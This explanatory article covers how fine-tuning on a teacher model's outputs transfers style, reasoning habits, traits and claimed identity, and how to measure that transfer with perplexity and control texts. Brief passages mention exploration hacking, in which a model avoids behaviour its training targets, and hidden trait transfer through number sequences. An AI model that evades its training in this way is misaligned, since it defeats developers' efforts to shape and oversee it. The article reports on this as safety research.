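# Does fine-tuning on another model's outputs transfer its style, and how can perplexity measure it?

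## Training one model on another model's text

A large language model writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Developers train it first on a very large body of text, then on a smaller set of example answers that show how it should respond. Other language models, called teachers, now write many of these examples, and the model trained on them is called the student. After training, the student often sounds like its teacher. The resemblance may come from borrowed wording, a borrowed way of working through problems, a real gain in skill, or a mixture of these that is hard to separate by reading.

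Developers train on other models' text mostly because it is cheap, quick to collect and good enough. Lambert's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* puts the price of one human preference judgement at $1 to $10 or more and that of a model's judgement at under a cent. Lambert also thinks that models already write better example answers than most human writers at scale. A small student model that learns a large teacher's reasoning also costs less to run than the teacher. Safety researchers are also interested in this kind of training, and the 2026 post *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* treats it as a possible remedy for exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying the behaviour that its training is meant to reinforce.

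### Tokens and the training loss

The small pieces, called tokens, can be characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, 100 tokens are roughly 75 English words. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and this list of probabilities is called the next-token distribution. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. To write, the program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

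Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers. At each position, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability the model gives to the token that comes next in the example. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter notes that this is the same objective as in the original training, except that developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the calculation so that the model learns to produce answers, not questions. After SFT, a model asked "What is the capital of France?" answers the question, where before it might have continued with more questions about capitals.

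To build a training set from a teacher model, developers collect prompts, run the teacher on them and save its answers. Many then discard answers with a wrong final result. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 920 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and saved one answer to each from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They kept all 920 answers, including the 15 percent or so that were wrong, and trained a student model on the full set five times.

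In this procedure, the student trains only on text the teacher has written. In an older method, knowledge distillation in the strict sense, the student learns to match the teacher's full probability distribution over the next token at every position. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) write in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* that training on text dominates for reasoning because companies often withhold their models' probabilities and because models from different families split text into tokens differently.

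Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the teacher's answer and $p_\theta$ for the student's probabilities. The loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, is then

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Each term $-\log p_\theta$ is the surprisal of one token, so the loss is the average surprisal of the teacher's tokens. With natural logarithms, a token the student gave probability 0.9 has a surprisal of about 0.1, and one it gave probability 0.1 has a surprisal of about 2.3. The exponential of the loss is the student's perplexity on the answer.

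The formula weights all tokens equally. *VCORE* (2025) describes the resulting update as a uniform average over all the next-token predictions. Suppose an answer has 40 tokens, 2 of which state the result. Another 30 are predictable from grammar and context, and the student already gives each of them a probability of 0.95. At the remaining 8, the teacher used one of several phrases that would have worked, and the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 0.1. It also gives 0.1 to each result token. The predictable tokens then contribute 1.5 to the total surprisal, the result tokens 4.6, and the phrasing tokens 18.4, so three quarters of the loss comes from phrasing. If the student could already solve the problem and gave each result token 0.9, the result's share would drop to about 1 percent.

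Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, measured token by token how well students fitted long mathematical solutions. About 55 percent of tokens in DeepSeek-R1's solutions had a surprisal under 0.1 before the students trained on them, and about 75 percent did afterwards. The words that recur among the most surprising tokens are ones that steer the argument, such as "Perhaps", "Another" and "Now". For a representative group of these words, average surprisal fell from 3.5 to 1.5, so their typical probability rose from about 3 percent to about 22 percent. Much of what the students still had to learn was therefore when DeepSeek-R1 changes direction and how it signals the change.

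*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests which tokens a correct answer depends on. The method takes a correct solution, replaces one token with the model's next most probable alternatives, and lets the model finish each altered version. The token counts as critical only if every version ends in a wrong answer. Replacing "determine" with "calculate" typically does no harm. Critical tokens often made up less than 12 percent of the total. Training on those alone gave Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, an average of 59.2 percent on eleven mathematics benchmarks, against 52.8 percent for ordinary SFT. The models wrote the solutions themselves, so the experiment doesn't test how a teacher's style transfers. It does show that most terms in the ordinary SFT loss are for tokens with acceptable substitutes. The SFT update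 lowers the probability of these substitutes along with that of every wrong word, so an example containing "calculate" makes "determine" less likely in that position.

There is a more general way to see why the loss favours imitation. Let $q$ be the teacher's distribution over whole answers and $p$ the student's. Lambert's lecture derives the identity

$$H(q,p) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p).$$

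The left side is the student's average surprisal on the teacher's answers, now summed over each whole answer. $H(q)$ is the teacher's average surprisal on its own answers, which training the student cannot change. The last term, the KL divergence, is the extra surprisal from predicting the teacher's text with the student's distribution, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, wording included. A student that got every result right in its own words would still have a high loss. Training therefore pushes the student toward the teacher's wording, but the identity doesn't determine how far a few hundred examples will move it, or whether the new wording will also appear on prompts unlike the training ones.

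### Style and reasoning style

Style here means habits of wording, syntax, formatting and length that could change while the content stays the same. Reasoning style means habitual ways of working through a problem. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* gives phrases, sequence, steps, decompositions, checks and representations as examples. The invented answers below all calculate the price of three notebooks at £2.40 each with 10 percent off.

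| What differs | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The total comes to £6.48. | So you'd pay £6.48 altogether. |
| Formatting | Three notebooks cost £7.20, and the discount of £0.72 leaves £6.48. | Full price: £7.20 / Discount: £0.72 / **Total: £6.48** |
| Order of steps | 3 × £2.40 = £7.20, and 90% of that is £6.48. | 90% of £2.40 is £2.16, and 3 × £2.16 = £6.48. |

The order of steps is part of reasoning style, while the other differences are style in the everyday sense. Models have recognisable habits of the everyday kind. For example, Qwen models tend to write mathematics in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and surround it with markdown headings and lists. The same post reports that they stopped doing this after training on answers from Llama-8B, a small Meta model that seldom formats its chat answers that way.

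In reasoning, style and content are hard to separate. A habit of checking, for example, is part of how a model sounds and also part of how it gets things right. Suppose one of the notebook answers ended with "Check: £6.48 ÷ 3 = £2.16, which is 90% of £2.40." The sentence changes nothing here because the answer was already right, but it would have exposed an error in the multiplication.

Hu and colleagues' student model had picked up "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively" from DeepSeek-R1, so they blocked it from producing those words and a number of others. Its accuracy fell from 61.2 to 50.3 percent on the 2024 AIME problems and from 93.8 to 91.7 percent on MATH500, an easier set. The words, or the turns of thought that go with them, apparently helped the student solve problems, but it is hard to say how much. The ban also covered "but" and "me", and text without "but" may go wrong for reasons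 that have little to do with reflection, so the drop could overstate the effect. However, the student sometimes switched to Chinese to express the same doubts, which means the ban did not remove the habit completely.

Some reasoning habits affect a student's accuracy much less. Li and colleagues deleted a random tenth of the steps from every training solution and trained new students on what was left. Students of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that tends to follow one line of deduction, lost clearly more accuracy than students of DeepSeek-R1, which often branches into alternatives. Some of the DeepSeek-R1 students improved. Testing whether a reasoning habit is only style therefore requires changing the habit and checking whether accuracy stays the same, and the result can differ between teachers.

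### Four things that could transfer

A student model might pick up four things from a teacher model's text: surface phrasing, reasoning style, ability, and traits such as opinions or a claimed identity. These can transfer separately. For instance, the models that researchers trained in 2023 to imitate ChatGPT copied its style more than its ability.

Fine-tuning on another model's text can improve or worsen a student's ability to solve problems. Training on the 920 examples raised the score of Hu and colleagues' student on the 2024 AIME from 16.8 to 61.2 percent. The student also picked up DeepSeek-R1's style, and so few examples probably changed how it used its existing knowledge more than they added to it. Kajitsuka and colleagues fine-tuned students that developers had already tuned to follow instructions. In most of the student and teacher combinations they tried, the student scored lower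 than before on five mathematics benchmarks. They then chose tasks on which the teachers had been far ahead of the students, and most students improved on those.

A student model can acquire a teacher's traits even from text that has no phrasing to copy. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature* in 2026, describes experiments in which a teacher with some trait, such as a marked fondness for owls, wrote only sequences of numbers. Students trained on the numbers acquired the trait, even after the researchers had rigorously removed any reference to it. The effect appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model or from ones that behaved alike.

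Training a model on another model's text can sometimes transfer the identity it claims, even between model families. *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that OLMo-3-32B, an open model, identified itself as Claude in 52.8 percent of samples after training on answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 2.8 percent after training on human answers. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 produced little transfer, so the result depends heavily on the teacher. A model calling itself Claude is also weak evidence that it has acquired Claude's character. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* proposes testing for this by adding the single line "You are Claude" to a model's instructions and measuring whether its behaviour shifts towards Claude's or only its self-description changes.

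### Off-model, on-model and on-policy training

Off-model text is training text that a model other than the student wrote, and on-model text is text that the student wrote. On-policy training is narrower than training on on-model text because the current student must generate the text during training, and a teacher or a reward then supplies feedback on it. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes the version with a teacher as guidance on answers that the student generates. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) classifies SFT on a teacher's tokens as off-policy distillation.

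The difference between "off-policy" and "off-model" text matters for questions of style, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) had a student rewrite answers by GPT-4.1 and then trained it on the rewrites. Most researchers would call such text off-policy, yet training on it preserved more of the student's ability on a science test than training on GPT-4.1's own rewrites did. The distinction that matters to de la Fuente and Conmy is whether the student itself wrote the reasoning. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* supports the same point with models that wrote answers under an instruction to talk like a pirate and were then trained on those answers without the instruction. Their performance hardly changed, except on an instruction-following test that directly penalises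 the pirate style.

| Training text | Whose text | On-policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's answers, saved in advance | Off-model | No |
| Teacher's answers after the student rewrites them | On-model, in de la Fuente and Conmy's sense | No |
| Student's answers under a pirate instruction, used without it | On-model | No |
| Student's ordinary answers, saved before training | On-model | Only at the first step |
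| Fresh answers from the student during training, with feedback | On-model | Yes |

The top and bottom rows also differ in what the student practises. In SFT on saved answers, the student learns to predict each token from text the teacher wrote. In use, it has to continue its own text, and one odd token can lead it into text unlike anything in the training set. Lambert cites a result from imitation learning that such errors can grow with the square of the answer's length, but linearly if the learner practises on its own attempts. Lambert calls this more of an analogy for language models.

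On-policy training can still transfer the teacher's style. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, and training then favours tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does. Those probabilities depend on wording as well as substance, so training can pull the student towards the teacher's style. A reward for correct final answers does not create this pull. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* (2026) trained copies of one small Llama model with identical prompts and formatting, varying only whether the student or the teacher generated the text.

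These distinctions affect how to interpret the finished student's scores. A judge who likes the teacher's tidy lists may credit a student that copies them with the teacher's competence. A drop in score can also mislead. Qwen models trained on Llama-8B's chat answers did worse at mathematics, but a little training on chat answers they had written before then usually restored their scores, without any mathematics lessons. An evaluator who saw only the lower scores would have concluded that the ability was gone. When a trait has been passed on through lists of numbers, reading the training text will not reveal it, so the *Nature* paper suggests that safety evaluations may have to examine where a model and its training data came from as well as how the model behaves.

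## Computing perplexity and reading it as familiarity

SFT lowers the model's average surprisal on its training text, and an evaluator can compute the same average for any finished text. A low average means that the model would be fairly likely to write such a text. Perplexity puts this average on a scale that is easier to read. Comparing the student's perplexity on the teacher's writing before and after fine-tuning gives an estimate of how much more familiar that writing has become.

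### From token probabilities to perplexity

For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the perplexity of a model $p$ is

$$\mathrm{PPL}_p(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, equivalently define perplexity as the $T$-th root of one over the probability of the whole text. The root corrects for length; without it, long texts would nearly always look less expected than short ones, because each token multiplies the probability by a number below one.

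The table follows an invented five-token answer by a teacher, scored under the student before and after training.

| Token | Probability before | Surprisal before | Probability after | Surprisal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Average surprisal | | 1.06 | | 0.53 |
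| Perplexity | | 2.89 | | 1.69 |

Before training, the product of the five probabilities is 0.005. The perplexity is the fifth root of 1/0.005, or 200, which is 2.89. The surprisals give the same result, since they average 1.06 and $e^{1.06}$ is 2.89. After training, the product is 0.072 and the perplexity is 1.69.

Perplexity can be read as a number of equally likely options. Jurafsky and Martin use a toy language whose only words are "red", "blue" and "green". A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text in this language. A model that gives "red" 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on "red red red red blue", although three words are still possible at every step. The untuned student's perplexity of 2.89 is therefore close to that of a model choosing among three equally likely tokens each time.

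The fourth token accounts for 60 percent of the fall in total surprisal. If that token is a connective the teacher uses often, the student has mostly picked up phrasing, but if it is a digit in the result, the student may have learned to solve the problem. The perplexity is 1.69 in both cases, so the surprisal of every token is worth saving along with the average.

### Entropy and KL divergence

A raw perplexity depends on how far apart two models are and also on how varied the writer is. To separate the two, let $q(v)$ be the probability that the teacher writes token $v$ in some context, and $p(v)$ the probability the student gives it. The student's surprisal at $v$ splits as

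$$-\log p(v) = -\log q(v) + \log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}.$$

The teacher writes $v$ with probability $q(v)$, so averaging over what the teacher writes gives

$$\underbrace{-\sum_v q(v)\log p(v)}_{H(q,p)} = \underbrace{-\sum_v q(v)\log q(v)}_{H(q)} + \underbrace{\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)}.$$

This is Lambert's identity for a single token instead of a whole answer. The left side is the cross-entropy. $H(q)$, the teacher's entropy, is high when the teacher varies its wording and zero when it always writes the same token. *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) shows that the token-level divergences add up to the divergence between the models' distributions over whole answers, provided the contexts come from the writer's own text.

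Perplexity is therefore a product, $e^{H}$ times $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, and a low value can come from either factor. Suppose teacher A writes formulaic text with an entropy of 0.3 per token, and the student's divergence from it is 0.5. Teacher B's text is more varied, with an entropy of 1.0, but the student's divergence from it is only 0.1. The student's perplexity is 2.2 on A's text and 3.0 on B's. An evaluator using raw perplexity would conclude that the student is closer to A, when it is much closer to B.

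### Teacher text under the student, student text under the teacher

Perplexity can be measured in two directions, and the results can conflict. For example, a teacher might open its answers with "Certainly" 80 percent of the time and "Sure" 20 percent, while the untuned student uses "Certainly" 10 percent of the time and "Sure" 90 percent. After training, the student uses "Certainly" 70 percent of the time and "Sure" 30 percent.

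The teacher's openings have an average surprisal of $0.8 \times 2.303 + 0.2 \times 0.105 = 1.863$ under the untuned student, for a perplexity of 6.44. Under the trained student, the average surprisal is $0.8 \times 0.357 + 0.2 \times 1.204 = 0.526$, for a perplexity of 1.69. The untuned student's openings have an average surprisal of $0.1 \times 0.223 + 0.9 \times 1.609 = 1.471$ under the teacher, for a perplexity of 4.35. After training, the student's openings have a perplexity of 1.89 under the teacher.

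| Student's share of "Certainly" | Teacher text under the student | Student text under the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (before training) | 6.44 | 4.35 |
| 70% (after training) | 1.69 | 1.89 |
| 80% (same as the teacher) | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 100% | infinite | 1.25 |

The teacher's entropy is 0.500, so no student's perplexity on the teacher's text can be below $e^{0.500} = 1.65$. When the teacher scores a student's text, perplexity can fall below that value. A student that always says "Certainly" scores 1.25, lower than the teacher scores on its own text, even though the student has lost "Sure" altogether. In this direction, the log perplexity is $H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, where $H(p)$ is the student's own entropy. The two terms are 0.611 and 0.028 for the 70/30 student, and 0 and 0.223 for the student that always says "Certainly". The second student diverges from the teacher eight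 times as much but gets a lower perplexity because its output never varies.

Scoring teacher text under the student measures whether the student gives reasonable probability to everything the teacher tends to write. A phrase the student would never use raises the perplexity sharply. Scoring student text under the teacher measures whether the teacher might have written the student's answers. This has the advantage of testing text the student actually produces, but it doesn't penalise the student for leaving out half of the teacher's repertoire. An evaluator can correct for low variety by also scoring the student's text under the student and subtracting the student's average surprisal from the teacher's, which gives an estimate of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$. Even then, a low value under some model is not enough to identify that model as the teacher.

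Narrow students do occur in practice. Zucchet and Linderman trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with larger Qwen models as teachers. The student's entropy fell when training minimised $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, the usual choice in on-policy distillation, and rose when it minimised $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$. Both effects held for every teacher, whichever model wrote the training answers. A student trained by on-policy distillation may therefore score well under its teacher partly because it writes less varied text.

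SFT minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$. Zucchet and Linderman prove that once training has settled at an optimum, the student's average entropy on the training data equals its loss. It therefore exceeds the teacher's entropy by exactly the remaining KL divergence. After SFT, checkpoints of OLMo 2, a family of open models, fit this result closely on the fine-tuning data but no longer on the original pretraining data. Ordinary SFT should thus leave a student somewhat more varied than its teacher, at least on text like the training text. An evaluator can still make the student look narrow by sampling its answers with settings that favour the most probable token.

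### Before and after, with control text

For a fixed set of teacher answers, the teacher's entropy is the same before and after the student trains. It cancels when the evaluator subtracts one log perplexity from the other:

$$\log \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{after}} - \log \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{before}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{after}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{before}}).$$

This holds approximately for a finite sample of answers. In the two-word case, the change is $0.526 - 1.863 = -1.34$. The before-and-after comparison removes the problem of varied and formulaic teachers, but it doesn't show that the student moved towards this teacher in particular. Fine-tuning on almost any set of helpful answers teaches a model to respond in a certain format, stay on certain topics and stop at a certain length, which makes many other answers more probable too.

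Fine-tuning can also raise perplexity on text in general. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) reports perplexity per word for several models on the same collection of text. Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 9.86 before chat training and 13.91 after it, while OLMo 2 7B went from 9.80 to 12.76. These are rises of 0.34 and 0.26 in log perplexity. A rise of that size could hide a move towards a teacher's phrasing, because perplexity on the teacher's text might hardly fall even if it fell a lot relative to perplexity on other text.

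Control text deals with both problems. The evaluator collects answers to the same prompts from people or from a different model, scores them under the untuned and the trained student, and subtracts the change:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{\mathrm{PPL}^{\text{teacher}}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{PPL}^{\text{teacher}}_{\text{before}}} - \log\frac{\mathrm{PPL}^{\text{control}}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{PPL}^{\text{control}}_{\text{before}}}.$$

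Suppose the student's perplexity falls from 2.9 to 1.7 on the teacher's text and from 3.0 to 2.6 on another model's text. The log changes are $-0.53$ and $-0.14$, so $\Delta$ is about $-0.39$. If perplexity on the teacher's text had fallen only by the same proportion as on the other model's text, it would have ended at 2.5. The actual 1.7 is about a third lower.

The interpretation of $\Delta$ depends on the control text. Chat models share many habits, such as using headings and closing with an offer of help. If the control comes from a model with the same habits as the teacher, the subtraction removes part of the transfer the evaluator wanted to find. If the control is human answers, $\Delta$ overstates what came from this particular teacher, because training on any chat model would move the student away from human writing and toward habits most chat models share. Using both kinds of control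 gives a range. The teacher and control texts should also start at similar perplexities. Perplexity cannot go below 1, so the log perplexity of a control text that starts at 1.2 can fall by at most 0.18. The untuned student's own answers make a useful third set, since a rise in their perplexity shows that the student is moving away from its old phrasing.

### Technical traps

A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens, and model families use different ones. Jurafsky and Martin warn that the perplexities of two models are comparable only if their vocabularies are identical. Perplexity can therefore be used to compare a student before and after fine-tuning, unless fine-tuning added tokens, but not to compare a Llama student with a Qwen student. For example, a passage of 1,000 bytes (about 1,000 English characters) might be 200 tokens with a perplexity of 4 for one model, and 250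 tokens with a perplexity of 3.03 for another. The second model looks better, but the passage's total surprisal is 400 bits under both.

The usual remedy is to divide by bytes, which belong to the text and not to the tokenizer. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses the formula

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{\text{average surprisal}}{\ln 2},$$

which gives 0.4 for both models. In *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), tokens of English web text average about 4.73 bytes, and at that rate a token perplexity of 2.9 comes to 0.32 bits per byte. Tjuatja and Neubig instead multiply the probabilities of the tokens within each word and compare the models word by word.

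Bits per byte still isn't neutral between tokenizers. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) tested it on models that had learned nothing and gave every token the same probability. A neutral measure would score these models equally, but with two published tokenizers of about 200,000 tokens each, their scores on English text differed by 0.88 bits per byte. Tokenizers turn common strings into single tokens, so even a uniform model favors ordinary text, by an amount that varies between tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure can give untrained models equal scores, give equal scores to equal predictions and also reserve the best score for the true distribution. Subtracting a starting score removes the tokenizer's initial advantage, but the result measures how much a model's score has changed, not how well the model predicts the text. Studies of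 transfer measure change, so the change in bits per byte during fine-tuning is the more useful figure for comparing two students with different tokenizers.

**Prompt and chat template.** Both students should get the same prompt, but only the answer's tokens should count toward perplexity. *TuneShift-KD* (2026), which describes a method for passing on what a fine-tuned model has learned, computes perplexity this way. In the code in Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, setting a token's label to −100 keeps the token in the context but leaves it out of the average. Input to chat models also includes a template, a fixed set of marker tokens around each turn. Without the template, a chat model scores the answer as a continuation of ordinary text, so the template has to be the same in both measurements.

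The markers themselves should not count towards the average. If the first example included five predictable markers with a surprisal near zero, the total of 5.30 would be spread over ten tokens. The untuned student's perplexity would then drop from 2.89 to 1.70, which is almost exactly the effect of the training. The marker that ends the answer is a special case, because counting it also measures how well the student predicts where the teacher stops. Jurafsky and Martin count the end of a sentence but not its beginning, which is nearly certain. The evaluator should decide in advance whether length is part of the style under study.

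A text's perplexity depends partly on how it is divided when it is too long for the model's context window, the number of tokens the model can read at once. Hugging Face scored the same collection of Wikipedia text in two ways, using a version of GPT-2 that reads 1,024 tokens. The perplexity was 19.44 with separate blocks and 16.44 when the window moved forward 512 tokens at a time, which gave most tokens more text before them. Long reasoning traces can exceed the context window, in which case the windows should overlap in the same way for every set of answers.

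The first tokens of a text tend to have high surprisal because little context precedes them. For this reason, *Ask a Local* (2025) leaves out up to five tokens at the start of each question when it puts different models' scores on a common scale. If the teacher writes shorter answers than the control, these early tokens make up a larger share of the teacher's average surprisal.

The result also depends on whether we pool tokens across answers or average each answer's perplexity. Suppose one answer has 10 tokens with an average surprisal of 2.0 and another has 990 tokens with an average of 0.5. Pooling all the tokens gives a perplexity of 1.67, while averaging the two answers' perplexities gives 4.52. Pooling suits most questions about a body of text, but a few very long answers can dominate the result.

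**Sampling temperature.** Sampling at temperature $\tau$ raises each next-token probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one, so temperatures below 1 sharpen the distribution and temperatures above 1 flatten it. At 0.5, the two-word teacher would produce "Certainly" 94 percent of the time. The perplexity of its text would fall from 1.69 to 1.50 under the trained student and rise from 6.44 to 8.79 under the untuned student. The log change would go from $-1.34$ to $-1.77$, even though the teacher and both students were the same. Teacher and control answers should be sampled at the same temperature, preferably 1, which leaves the models' distributions unchanged.

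A student model may give an answer high probability because it memorised that answer in training. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on medical texts, repeating sequences eight times, then gave it the first half of each. The model completed the second half more accurately where its perplexity was lower. Hu and colleagues' student trained on its 920 answers five times, so low perplexity on them would be weak evidence of a general change in style.

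How much fine-tuning lowers perplexity depends on the text. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports perplexities for Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on training text and on unseen text from the same source. On Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell by 15.0 percent for the training text and 14.7 percent for the unseen text, so nearly all of the gain carried over. On news articles, it fell by about 6 and 5 percent respectively. Across all sources, the largest falls were 38 percent on training text, for a set of stories, and 34 percent on unseen text. An evaluator needs new prompts with fresh answers from the teacher to measure how much of a fall carries over.

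**Content and difficulty.** Text with low perplexity is familiar to the model, but it is not always good. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compared the perplexities of a handful of continuations under a version of OLMo 2. A repetitive continuation and a very simple one had the lowest perplexities, while a short, well-formed one that used the word "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest. If a teacher answers harder questions or its subject calls for rarer words, its outputs will have higher perplexity for reasons unrelated to its style.

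Goyal, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Style Transfer with Discriminative Feedback on Disjoint Corpus*, fine-tuned one model on positive reviews and another on negative ones, and used the models' perplexities to judge whether a rewritten sentence had the intended style. Positive reviews had a perplexity of 6.93 under the positive model and 9.96 under the negative one, while negative reviews had 7.71 under the negative model and 9.69 under the positive one. Each kind of review was more familiar to the model trained on that kind. But positive and negative reviews make different claims, so part of the gap must be content. Goyal and colleagues warn that a sentence in the right style can have high perplexity because of its subject, and they first trained their models on Wikipedia to reduce this effect.

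Perplexity necessarily depends on both wording and content. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that when several texts reach the same outcome, a score that doesn't depend on which of them was used cannot reserve its best value for the true distribution over exact texts. The log score behind perplexity does reserve its best value for that distribution, so it must depend on wording, which is why it can detect style. Because the same total also depends on the result a text reaches, the evaluator has to hold content steady separately, for example by keeping only prompts on which teacher and control reach the same correct result. If the student has only learned to solve the problems, the perplexity of both the teacher's and the control's answers should then fall.

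A single average can also hide opposite changes. Tjuatja and Neubig found that two models with nearly the same overall perplexity could still differ clearly on certain groups of words, such as those in particular kinds of formatting or sentence structure. The same scoring works for individual sentences, and studies of reasoning style compare sentence probabilities under three models.

**Closed models.** Many companies don't release the probabilities that these calculations need. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Google's Gemini returned them in version 2.5 Pro but stopped with 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude has never returned them. OpenAI reduced the number of alternatives shown per token from 20 in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to 5 in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI no longer returns probabilities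 when its models run in reasoning mode. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), 710 models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, responded to a test request, and 164 of them returned probabilities. Even a list of the top five tokens has limited use for scoring a student's text, because the student's token may not be on it.

A missing probability can be estimated by sampling. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) sampled up to 16 continuations of the same text from an open model and counted how often the next token matched. The estimates ranked texts in nearly the right order, which was enough for that method, but perplexity depends on the probabilities themselves. A token with a probability of 0.1 fails to appear in 16 samples about 19 percent of the time, and an estimate of zero makes the perplexity infinite.

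When the teacher is closed, the practical choice is to score its text under the student. This requires only the teacher's answers and the student's probabilities, which the people who trained the student can usually access.

### A procedure

1. Save a copy of the student before training. Decide which habits count as style, and whether length is one of them.
2. Choose a few hundred prompts that are not in the training set. Include some that resemble the training prompts and some that don't, and keep the two groups separate.
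3. Collect fresh answers from the teacher and from at least one other model, at temperature 1 and with the same length limit. Add human answers if possible, and the untuned student's own answers.
4. Where prompts have a definite result, keep those on which the teacher and the control both got it right. Remove any answer that closely matches a training example.
5. Put every answer into the student's chat template, identically for both measurements. Exclude the prompt and the fixed markers from the score.
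6. Run the untuned and the trained student over all the answers and save the surprisal of every token.
7. For each set of answers, pool the tokens and compute the log perplexity before and after. Check that teacher and control text start from similar values, then compute $\Delta$. To compare students with different tokenizers, use the change in bits per byte.
8. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts, since tokens in the same answer are not independent. If there is money for it, train the student again with a different random seed.
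9. List the tokens whose surprisal fell most relative to the control. Connectives, openings and formatting suggest phrasing, and numbers or technical terms suggest content.
10. If the teacher's probabilities are available, score the trained student's new answers under both the teacher and the student. Subtract the student's average surprisal from the teacher's, so that a student with little variety doesn't pass for a close match.

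## Testing whether phrasing transfers

If the student's perplexity on its teacher's text falls, the student has become better at predicting that text. To find out whether this particular teacher's phrasing caused the change, an experimenter has to train more copies of the student on other writers' answers and compare the results.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran a small version of this test in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*. They collected answers to the same prompts from the chat versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B, and trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on each set. They then had both copies write new answers and trained a classifier, a separate model, to predict which copy wrote each one. It was right 98.9 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. The copies started out identical and were trained on the same prompts, so nearly all of the difference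 between them must come from the Llama and Gemma answers.

Sun and colleagues also trained the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, and a classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 percent. Both models may have moved towards ChatGPT's style, but any two models trained on the same answers would probably become more alike. Only a comparison with a pair trained on human answers could show how much of the fall was due to ChatGPT.

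Even 98.9 percent accuracy doesn't show that the students resemble their teachers. A classifier trained on the students' answers can tell the students apart by any consistent difference, including a habit neither teacher has. To measure resemblance, the experimenter trains the classifier on the teachers' answers and applies it to the students'.

### Controls and what they rule out

| Part of the design | What it rules out |
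|---|---|
| One student, one set of prompts and one training recipe for all writers | Differences in topic or amount of training |
| Human-written answers | Changes that fine-tuning on any good answers would cause |
| Several teacher models | A general drift towards chatbot writing |
| A control teacher with the same answer format | Phrases that come from the template |
| Names of models and companies removed | Plain copying of a name |
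| New prompts on neutral subjects | Memorised answers, and words that belong to the training topics |
| Several training runs with different random seeds | A lucky or unlucky run |

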